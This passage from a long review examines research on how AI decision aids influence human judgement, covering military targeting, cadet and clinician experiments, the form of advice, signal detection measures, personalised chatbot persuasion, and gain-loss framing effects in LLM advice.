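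Woodcock gives three reasons why a machine's recommendation could not replace a commander's proportionality judgement. The judgement concerns a particular attack in its particular circumstances, while a machine-learning model assesses a case by its resemblance to earlier ones. The judgement is also qualitative, whereas the model's output is a probability. Finally, it involves placing a value on human life, which she thinks requires some understanding of what it means to lose a life. A commander who relied on the recommendation would therefore replace the legal judgement with something else, even if the two happened to agree.

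Informing systems leave the judgement to the commander but can still shape it. Woodcock worries about bias, opacity, and unreliable results in situations unlike the training data. For example, a system that counts civilians has to classify people as civilians or fighters. If it has learned to associate armed men of a certain age with fighters, it may leave some civilians out of the count. The commander would then reason soundly from a number that is too low, and might have no way to discover why it is low.

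A small change to the display can blur the useful distinction between information and recommendation. "Six expected deaths" is information, but if the display also showed "limit: 10" and coloured the figure green, most people would read it as a recommendation. The bars in the investment game also gave only information, yet they changed how players weighed each trait.

Some lawyers are more optimistic and suggest that programmers could build cautious, adjustable limits on civilian harm into autonomous weapons. Others have called for research into whether machines would comply with the law better than soldiers. Woodcock rejects that comparison because she thinks the law demands a certain quality of decision-making as well as a certain result. This is probably the main point of disagreement. Suppose an aid reliably halved civilian deaths but left commanders unable to explain their decisions.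 Someone who thinks the rule exists to save lives would want to use the aid. Woodcock could accept that the lives matter and still say that nobody had applied the standard.

### What experiments with cadets found

Both the hopes and the fears about AI decision support depend on soldiers paying attention to what the AI tells them. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do with 81 trainee officers in Australia. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol in 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. Someone came into view with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the trainee could click to shoot. Shooting was correct only if the person had a weapon.

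Some clips carried text labels that imitated vision AI, software that detects and names objects on a screen. The labels were sometimes wrong. After 54 trainees had taken part, the labels seemed to make no difference, so the researchers darkened and blurred the footage for another 27 in case the original clips had been too easy. These are the shares of correct decisions:

| Footage | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label |
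|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(The paper attributes these percentages to the clips with the camera, but they average to its overall figures for all clips, 77.6% and 69.4%.) None of the differences between labels was statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the other features of the clips. With blurred footage, the trainees did best when the labels were wrong.

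The object the person carried mattered far more. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision was 94% for a man in military clothing with a rifle but only 32% for the same man with a camera, which had an unusual shape. By that estimate, about two-thirds of trainees would have shot an unarmed man in clear footage. This suggests that trainees needed little evidence to see a threat (a low response criterion), although the researchers interpret their results as a sign that trainees hesitated to shoot. Correct labels did not noticeably help.

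In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer some explanations for the same results. The briefing had warned trainees that labels might be wrong, and people may trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar tool. Many trainees also said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing a mistake.

The experiment is too small to rule out an effect of the labels. For a man in military clothing with a rifle, in blurred footage, the model's estimated probability of a correct decision is about 87% with an incorrect label and about 70% with no label. This gap is large and in an unexpected direction, but it wasn't statistically significant. More importantly for cut-off values and shortlists, the trainees could see the person for themselves. A commander can't tell by looking at a building that a strike is expected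 to kill six people, and so has much less evidence for checking that number than a gunner has for checking a label.

Advice did change some answers in a study by Kahn and colleagues. In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

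| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The top row shows harmful flips as a share of all the easier trials with an AI adviser, whether its advice was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, so cadets were about half as likely to abandon a correct answer because of it.

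Kahn and colleagues call the bottom row algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement. They conclude that it was more common than automation bias in both groups. The figure may be unreliable, however. They say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's initial answer, but the number of trials seems too high for that. With 702 people, five easier rounds each, and an AI adviser in four of nine conditions, we would expect about 1,560 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the paper reports 1,592. If the count includes trials in which the AI agreed, a cadet who was right and kept her answer after the AI confirmed it would count as averse to algorithms.

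The evidence for a difference between cadets and the public is stronger, but the cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think military education may help. Cadets also changed their answers less often whether the adviser was an AI or a human, and they did much better on the practice task, with 77% correct against 52%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not adjust for every difference between American cadets in 2025 and Swedish or Japanese students in 2022.

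Describing the adviser as extensively tested, rather than still being tested, nearly doubled how often cadets changed their answer, from 4.6% to 8.5% of the time. Chance determined whether the advice was right in the experiment, so the description was no guide to the advice's accuracy, though outside a laboratory it would be sensible to give a tested adviser more weight.

Neither experiment involved a proportionality judgement. A closer test would give experienced officers the same strike and evidence to assess, and vary only the cut-off value or the other options on the shortlist. This could show whether officers approved the strike more often under a higher cut-off, and whether they stopped looking for precautions when the estimate fell below it.

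### The case for decision aids

Commanders already make these decisions with too much information and too little time, and they make mistakes even without AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University says commanders are interested in AI because they have to combine a lot of information quickly when lives depend on the result. Kahn and colleagues cite the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System and a staff of 20 to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 people. This is strong evidence of efficiency, but it does not show that the corps judged civilian harm any better.

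Ignoring a machine's output can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output, an error that a general policy of distrusting software would not have prevented.

CSET distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about what people will do, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. In the apartment example, the system might estimate quite well how far a blast would reach. Its estimate of the number of people at home would be less reliable, and its estimate of how much the loss of one command post would change the enemy's plans would be the least reliable. A display that gives all three to the same number of decimal places hides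 this difference. CSET recommends that commanders authorise an aid only for particular settings, that operators in lethal operations pass an examination, and that units renew their certification regularly.

Dorsey's remedies include slowing down the most serious decisions and training commanders with past cases instead of numerical thresholds. She also wants armies to compare the civilian harm they expected from each strike with the harm that followed, using the same measures for both. This would show whether estimates are consistently too low. It requires a numerical estimate recorded before the strike, so her proposal still relies on some of the quantification she criticizes. The estimate of six deaths would be more useful for comparison with the actual toll than it is for comparison with a limit of ten.

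## How the form of AI advice changes the decision

Woodcock distinguishes military systems that recommend from those that inform, and the distinction also applies to other decision aids. A designer can present the same model output as an instruction, a risk warning, an argument for a verdict, or evidence that leaves the verdict to the user.

Suppose a crisis hotline uses AI to help its staff decide whether to send the police or a medical team to a man in distress. The advice could take four forms:

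- A recommendation names an action, such as "call the police".
- A descriptive flag reports a condition, such as "risk of violence", and leaves the action to the reader.
- A verdict with a written rationale adds an argument, such as "call the police, because he is shouting and has broken a window".
- Evidence for and against lists the facts that suggest violence and the facts that suggest the opposite, without a conclusion.

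*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) uses the phrase "recommend and defend" for systems that give an answer and then justify it. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, which gives people evidence without a recommendation. He argued that people naturally narrow a decision to a few possibilities and then look for points for and against each, so giving them an answer fits badly with how they think.

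### Recommendations and flags from the same biased model

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared AI recommendations with flags in a fictional crisis hotline. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians, by emailing hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls about men in mental health emergencies and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as Caucasian or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

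One group had no AI. The others received advice from GPT-2, an early LLM, in either an unbiased version or one that the researchers had trained to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Training on 2,000 short example sentences was enough to produce this bias. Some people saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". The flag appeared when the model would otherwise have recommended calling the police, and no flag appeared when it would have recommended sending medical help.

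The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two situations, so 1 means no difference. If people called the police for 40% of Caucasian men, the odds would be 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.54 would raise them to 1.03, which is a probability of 51%. These are the odds ratios for calling the police:

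| | No AI | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American men | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.54 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim men | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American men | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.55 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Only the figures for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. Clinicians were about as susceptible as the other participants. People without AI showed no detectable bias, but the summaries stated race and religion openly, which may have made them more careful. Adam and colleagues suggest that people might have shown more prejudice if a name or an accent had conveyed this information instead.

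In the same study, a recommendation from the biased model to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician would do so by 2.82, and the odds that a non-expert would by 3.82. The model's flags had no detectable influence on either group, with corresponding figures of 0.87 and 0.99.

But flags also weakened the effect of good advice. Recommendations from the unbiased model multiplied the odds of calling the police by 2.74 for clinicians and 2.87 for non-experts. Its flags multiplied them by only 1.57 and 1.18, and the 1.18 is not significantly different from 1. When people largely ignore a form of advice, they are protected from a bad model but also lose the benefit of a good one. The experiment can't show whether the protection outweighs the loss, because the researchers measured whom people sent the police to and did not score the decisions as right or wrong.

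The evidence that flags reduce bias is also weaker than the table suggests, because a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not prove that the groups differ. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that people followed recommendations more than flags, and that the two forms differed in their effect on decisions about Muslim men. But for clinicians' decisions about African-American men, the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 could easily be due to chance.

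A later experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), also used deliberately biased advice but added explanations about fairness to the recommendations. It reports that these explanations made people's decisions fairer. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations, and caution that a real AI might be more or less persuasive.

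### Separating skill from caution

Signal detection theory provides separate measures of a person's skill and of their response criterion.

Suppose a radiologist judges how strongly each scan suggests a tumour, and reports one when her impression is stronger than some cut-off. Scans with tumours give stronger impressions on average, but some healthy scans look suspicious and some tumours are faint. Her skill depends on how different the two kinds of scan look to her, and her caution on where she sets the cut-off.

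The hit rate, H, is the share of tumours that she reports. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of healthy scans that she wrongly reports as tumours. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Her sensitivity, d′, and her response criterion, c, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

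Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions from the two kinds of scan. The criterion is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means that she needs strong evidence before she reports a tumour, and a negative c means that weak evidence is enough. (The formulas assume that impressions vary equally for both kinds of scan.)

Suppose one radiologist has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20:

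d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68

c = −½[0.84 + (−0.84)] = 0

Another has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.34:

d′ = 1.28 − (−0.41) = 1.69

c = −½[1.28 + (−0.41)] = −0.43

Two radiologists can be almost equally good at telling tumours from healthy tissue, even if one is more cautious about reporting a tumour. If each reads 100 scans with tumours and 100 without, the more cautious one might miss 20 tumours and raise 20 false alarms, while the other misses 10 and raises 34. Their accuracy would be 80% and 78%. In a screening programme with 10 tumours in every 1,000 scans, the less cautious radiologist would find nine tumours instead of eight, but would raise about 337 false alarms instead of 198. An accuracy score alone can't show whether finding one more tumour justifies about 139 more false alarms.

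### Recommendations and the evidence people require

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to compare forms of advice. They gave 290 people in Britain puzzles of 16 words, some of them misleading, and asked them to judge whether a particular theme was present. Each person did ten practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without it. The AI's advice came from GPT-4 outputs that the researchers had prepared in advance and calibrated to be right 70% of the time.

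Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did sensitivity. The criterion did. These are the differences from people who had no AI:

| Form of advice | Difference in c |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

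People who received a recommendation had a lower criterion, meaning they were more willing to say that a theme was present. Those who received a recommendation alone or with an explanation lowered their criterion further between practice and test. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not predict their criterion. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because comparing accuracy would not reveal it.

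The explanation had the clearest effect. Results for a bare recommendation and for evidence without a recommendation differed by only 0.10, which may be due to chance because each estimate had a standard error of 0.06.

It is also unclear whether the shift did any harm. The baseline criterion in Benk and Miller's model was 1.16, which suggests that people were very reluctant to report a theme. Lowering it by 0.34 would leave it at 0.82, which is still reluctant. If themes were present in about half the puzzles and both kinds of error were equally bad, the best criterion would be 0, and the recommendations moved people closer to it. The researchers' main concern is forensic work, where a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion and a lower criterion could do much more harm.

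A lower measured criterion does not even prove that people demanded less evidence. Suppose someone working alone reports 30% of real themes and 5% of false ones, which gives a c of 1.08. An AI reports 70% of real themes and 30% of false ones. If she copies the AI in one puzzle out of five and judges the rest as before, her rates become:

H = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.38

F = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10

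In this invented example, her measured criterion, c, falls to 0.79, although her own standard of evidence hasn't changed. Her sensitivity also falls, from 1.12 to 0.98, but an experiment of this size might not detect that drop. Such occasional copying is automation bias, and it needs a different remedy from a general lowering of standards. To tell the two apart, researchers could check whether people's answers also change in puzzles where the AI gives no advice.

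### Evidence for and against without a verdict

In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received a bare recommendation. The extra time did not make them significantly more accurate.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no gain in performance either. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about each individual, such as age, education and working hours. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus. The evidence for and against was a feature-based explanation, shown both as bars and in words.

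He scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimated probability and the actual outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the person earned more than the median and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if not. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
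|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Probability only | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The version closest to Miller's proposal, in which people chose when to see the evidence, had the worst average score. But none of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that providing evidence on request worsens performance.

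The AI's evidence may not have helped for several reasons. The AI scored 0.178 on the same individuals, only slightly better than people working alone, so its evidence could not have improved their estimates much. Only 57 of the 91 people who had to ask for the evidence opened it in every round. Each person made four estimates, so luck also strongly influenced each score.

Kornowicz asked people afterwards how they had made their estimates. Those without AI mentioned 3.1 of the individual's characteristics on average, compared with 1.6 among those who could request evidence. He suggests that people with AI left some of the thinking to it. They may also have mentioned fewer characteristics because they wrote about the AI instead.

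Earlier results were more encouraging. Gajos and Mamykina found in 2022 that people decided better and learned more when they received an explanation without a recommendation. Kornowicz describes a 2024 experiment by Le and colleagues in which people classified houses as low, medium or high in price. Seeing evidence about several possible answers improved their decisions without slowing them down. They had only six characteristics to consider, and some of the evidence was on the screen from the start. Evidence without a recommendation may work best when there is little of it and people don't have to ask for it, but no experiment has shown this by varying both.

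### Verdicts with a written rationale

A written rationale might help people spot a bad AI verdict, since it gives them something to check. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 228 evaluators, who made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 real proposals. The evaluators worked without AI, with only the AI's verdict, or with its verdict and a rationale.

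*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the proposals came from a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community volunteers, and each worked under two of the three conditions. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and named the criteria for failure. Its rationales were plausible text generated by the same process as its verdicts, so they did not reveal how it had reached those verdicts.

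Evaluators who received AI advice, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those who received none. When the AI failed a proposal on an objective criterion, which evaluators could check against facts, including a rationale did not significantly change how often they followed the advice. On subjective criteria, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it included a rationale. The effects were similar for experts and volunteers.

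AI advice also increased overall agreement with the AI's verdicts, but sources differ on the amount. The conference paper gives 19%, while an abstract copied on the website Ethical Psychology (2025) gives 19 percentage points. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post and a weak source, reports that 54% of unaided decisions matched the AI's verdict, compared with roughly 75% of decisions made with its help. A 19% increase from 54% would reach only about 64%, so percentage points are more likely to be right.

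The researchers measured the quality of decisions by comparing them with those of an expert panel. In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI did better than people working alone, and rationales brought no improvement over bare verdicts. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a 2026 revision's conclusion that bare recommendations improved the quality of decisions and narrative explanations did not. In both versions, rationales made the AI more persuasive without making decisions more accurate, but only the 2025 version found that a verdict with a rationale was better than no AI at all.

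Rationales had their strongest effect when the AI recommended rejection. According to Wright, evaluators then followed more of its wrong rejections and turned down more proposals that the panel would have advanced. Okoone adds that they advanced fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected. In signal detection terms, evaluators seem to have raised their criterion for advancing a proposal. In the word puzzles, recommendations made people say yes more readily, so advice does not always push people in the same direction. For a funder looking for a few unusual successes, missing a good idea may be worse than giving a bad one a second look. The panel's verdict is only a benchmark, though, since nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded.

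The 2026 revision argues that people read the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal themselves. In the mouse-tracking data from *The Narrative AI Advantage*, however, evaluators who clicked more when the AI rejected a proposal on objective grounds were more likely to overrule the AI, particularly when it had given a rationale. A rationale may therefore help people who are willing to examine it. But those evaluators may have clicked more because they already doubted the verdict, in which case the rationale did not help them.

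DHInsights (2026) reports a similar worry from an experiment published in *Nature Medicine*. Primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images. Some saw only an AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation written by an LLM. DHInsights concludes that adding explanations may sometimes do more harm than good.

### Arguments fitted to the person

A chatbot can also vary its arguments from one person to the next. *Annie, Are You Okay* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested whether such personalisation changes decisions when the recommendation stays the same. The researchers asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments. The companies were real but anonymous, and were chosen to be about equally attractive. Each came with a case for investing and a case against. People ranked the stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for one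 particular ranking, and then ranked them again.

Rahman and colleagues independently varied two kinds of personalisation. In one, the AI matched its manner of speaking to the participant's personality. In the other, it tailored the framing and emphasis of its arguments to the participant's demographic details and values. To take an invented example, it might emphasise a company's steady income to someone who cares most about security. The recommended ranking, the evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

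Fitting the AI's arguments to the person raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% (about 42 to 71 people in groups of 120). It also roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the AI's manner of speaking to the person had no reliable effect on the rankings.

Neither kind of personalisation significantly changed people's ratings of the AI's response quality, correctness, intelligence or likeability, their two kinds of trust in it, or their willingness to use it again. With 240 people, the study could have missed small differences in these ratings. Even so, the results mean that a company that monitored only its users' ratings could miss a large change in their decisions.

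Participants noticed the personalisation and reported that the AI had influenced them more. People whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved further towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct. This may be partly because someone who already agrees with the AI has no room to move closer. Exploratory analyses suggested that people with less investment experience were more susceptible.

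A good financial adviser also relates advice to a client's values, so the change in rankings is not necessarily a sign of manipulation. But an adviser would normally use those values to choose what to recommend. Here the researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings without regard to the participant's values, and the AI used the values only to argue for it. The AI could have argued just as readily for a different ranking, which is a good reason to be wary of its personalised arguments, even though all six rankings were defensible.

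### Which comparisons tested framing

A strict test of framing changes the description but not the information. Most of these experiments changed both:

| Experiment | What stayed the same | What else changed with the form |
|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues, hotline calls | The model's output for each call | Whether the advice implied that the risk was high enough to act on |
| Benk and Miller, word puzzles | The puzzles | Whether people saw a verdict, supporting material or both |
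| Kornowicz, incomes | The individuals and the AI model | Whether people saw the AI's probability, its reasons or both |
| Lane and colleagues, proposals | The proposals and the AI's verdicts | Whether people saw an argument for the verdict |
| Rahman and colleagues, stocks | The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments | Which points the AI stressed and how it related them to the person |

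The hotline experiment comes closest to a strict test. The instructions linked the police to possible violence, so a flag for violence and a recommendation to call the police meant nearly the same thing, though they were not fully equivalent. Almost any distressed caller presents some risk of violence, and a recommendation implies that someone has judged the risk high enough to call the police. People in the flag groups also had to work out what the absence of a flag meant. Participants who gave more weight to the recommendation could have been responding sensibly to what it seemed to reveal, as Sher and McKenzie's idea of information leakage would predict.

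The stock experiment tested emphasis framing under unusually tight control. The other three compared different amounts of information. Their results matter for designing decision aids, but they do not show violations of description invariance.

*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports two experiments with 529 people that varied only how an LLM's explanation expressed one verified fact about a product's sustainability. A plain statement of the fact left choices at chance. Describing its good consequences, or adding a social norm about what other people do, roughly doubled the odds of a sustainable choice. However, the social norm also gives readers information about other people, which the plain statement does not.

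Researchers could remove the remaining difference between flags and recommendations by telling everyone in advance that the model flags a call when it would recommend the police and leaves it unflagged when it would recommend medical help. Both groups would then have the same information about every caller. If people still followed the recommendation more than the flag, the wording alone would be the cause.

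## How the wording of a question changes a model's advice

A user's question has a frame, just as an AI's recommendations, flags and rationales do. Someone considering surgery could tell a chatbot that 90% of patients survive it or that 10% die. If the chatbot's advice depends on which figure they type, the model is subject to a framing effect, which can influence the user's decision even if their own judgement is perfectly consistent.

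### Why a model may respond to the wording

An LLM breaks a message into short pieces of text and uses all of them to calculate how likely each possible next piece is. It adds one piece to its answer and repeats the calculation. "A 60% chance of success" and "a 40% chance of failure" are different inputs. A model may learn to treat them alike, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it. This follows from how the software works, but it is less clear why a particular wording pushes the answer in a particular direction.

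One likely source of this effect is the text that models learn from. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (2026) that LLMs tend to repeat the most common patterns of word use in their training data. If people who mention the chance of failure are usually arguing against a plan, a model could learn to follow such sentences with warnings. This would be Sher and McKenzie's information leakage, with the model as the listener. The warnings might even be sensible, since a user who writes about failure may be worried and want a cautious answer.

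Human feedback is another possible source of bias. After the initial training, developers usually ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes some biases to this stage, such as favouring the first option in a list. The three models it tested chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. But all three had already been through such training, so the result can't show that feedback caused the bias. A 2024 study by Itzhak and colleagues offers better evidence. According to *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026), that study found that training a model to follow instructions can strengthen some biases, including the certainty effect.

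Language models process text in a series of layers. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimated which answer each layer favoured in three small open models. When a new frame changed the final answer, the difference emerged mainly in the middle and later layers. This shows roughly where the frame affects the calculation, but not what in the training made the models sensitive to it. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models with and without the suspected human patterns in their training data.

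### FrameBench-HPS

The largest test of gain and loss wording in AI advice is FrameBench-HPS, which Zhang, Cui and colleagues published in October 2026 in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. It contains 240 decisions, divided equally among healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. GPT-5 drafted 288 candidate decisions, and the researchers selected and edited the final set.

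In one scenario, the user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's start-up. When the probability of success is 60%, the three versions of the question give it as:

- Gain: "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome"
- Loss: "a 40% chance that it will not lead to a positive financial outcome"
- Neutral: an estimated 60% probability of a positive outcome

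Every version then includes the question "What should I do?" The researchers used success probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, which makes 240 × 4 × 3 = 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered each prompt in a separate conversation. Each model had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", explain why, and rate the risk of the action and its own confidence from 1 to 5.

A complete group consists of one model's valid answers to all three versions of a scenario at one probability. In 2,153 of the 6,644 complete groups, or 32.4%, the model gave a different recommendation under the loss wording than under the gain wording:

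| Change from gain to loss wording | Groups | Share of all groups |
|---|---|---|
| "Uncertain" to "no" | 1,301 | 19.6% |
| "Yes" to "uncertain" | 681 | 10.2% |
| Other changes involving "uncertain" | 129 | 1.9% |
| Direct reversal between "yes" and "no" | 42 | 0.63% |

In 98.1% of the changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain", so a test that counted only direct reversals would have missed almost all of them. These smaller changes still matter because a user would probably keep thinking after "uncertain" but might drop the plan after "no".

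The 32.4% figure does not measure how strongly the wording affects a model, though. With only three possible answers, a small effect can change the answer of a model that is close to the line between "uncertain" and "no". On the five-point risk scale, the loss wording raised the average rating by just 0.285. The written answers differed slightly as well. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them. They thought the answers to the loss wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and guided the user more directly (3.55 against 3.23).

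All seven models were sensitive to the wording, but to different degrees:

| Model | Year | Recommendation changed | Direct reversal | Rise in risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2025 | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
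| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2025 | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the seven, raises the overall figure considerably. The other six average about 27%.

The loss wording raised the risk rating most when success was unlikely. The increase was 0.54 when the chance of success was 20%, 0.29 at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%. The size of the number in the question may explain this. When the chance of success is 20%, the loss wording gives an 80% chance of failure, but when it is 80%, the wording gives only a 20% chance of failure. The models' confidence followed a similar pattern. They were 0.79 points more confident under the loss wording at a 20% chance of success, but 0.14 points less confident at 80%.

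### Comparison with repeated runs

A model can give two different answers to exactly the same question, so some of these changes could be chance. To check, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and put every version to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times. Two answers to the same version disagreed 7.1% of the time. An answer to the gain version and an answer to the loss version disagreed 34.3% of the time, so chance can't account for most of the effect. (The researchers set the models to vary as little as possible. An ordinary chatbot would probably disagree with itself more often.)

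The conversational style made little difference. In matching runs, the recommendation changed in 34.2% of cases with the conversational style and 36.8% with the original. But each rewritten scenario kept a slot for the gain or loss sentence, so the experiment provides little evidence about other ways to express a loss. The loss sentence always contained the word "not" and the gain sentence never did, so the models might have been responding partly to the negation. A version with "a 40% chance of failure" could separate the effect of negation from the effect of describing a loss.

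The repeated runs also reversed the order of two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its recommendation in 32.0% of the conversational cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.1%, although Gemini had changed its recommendation more often in the full test. The repeated runs used different wording and fewer scenarios, and either difference could explain the reversal. A buyer could not safely use the table above to choose between these two models.

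These results don't show which answers were right. The start-up question doesn't give the size of the possible gain or loss, so "uncertain" may be the best answer to both versions. Zhang and colleagues found that a two-sided restatement removed most of the difference, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

### Attribute framing and the disease problem

The loss wording in FrameBench-HPS shifted the models' advice towards "no" on the start-up investment, which is the risky choice. This is the opposite of the effect in the disease problem, where people who read about deaths become more willing to gamble.

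This looks more like attribute framing. The model judges the plan more harshly when its chance of success is described negatively, as people do with ground beef labelled "25% fat". The questions don't specify what will happen if the user keeps the money, so there is no sure loss to escape by gambling.

Models do resemble people when they get a problem like the original one. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested six models in November 2026 on decisions about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each case 600 units were at risk, such as people or hectares. The sure option saved a third of them, and the gamble would save either all or none. The researchers wrote each problem in both gain and loss terms and ran each version 30 times per model, which gave 120 runs for each wording:

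| Model | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 |

Every model chose the gamble more often when the question was worded in terms of losses, as people do. GPT-4o-mini was tested in both studies, and loss wording moved it away from the risky action in one and towards the gamble in the other. A general tendency to take more risks under loss wording can't explain both results.

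The explicated valence account, DeKay's preferred explanation for human framing effects, can explain why loss wording has opposite effects in the disease problem and FrameBench-HPS. On that account, an option looks better when its description gives only its good side and worse when it gives only its bad side. The sure option has the one-sided description in the disease problem, so the loss wording makes it look worse and the gamble look better by comparison. In FrameBench-HPS, the loss wording makes the risky action look worse because that action has the one-sided description. Nobody has tested this explanation on models, but it covers both results with one rule and doesn't require a model to feel anything about losses.

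### Models and students

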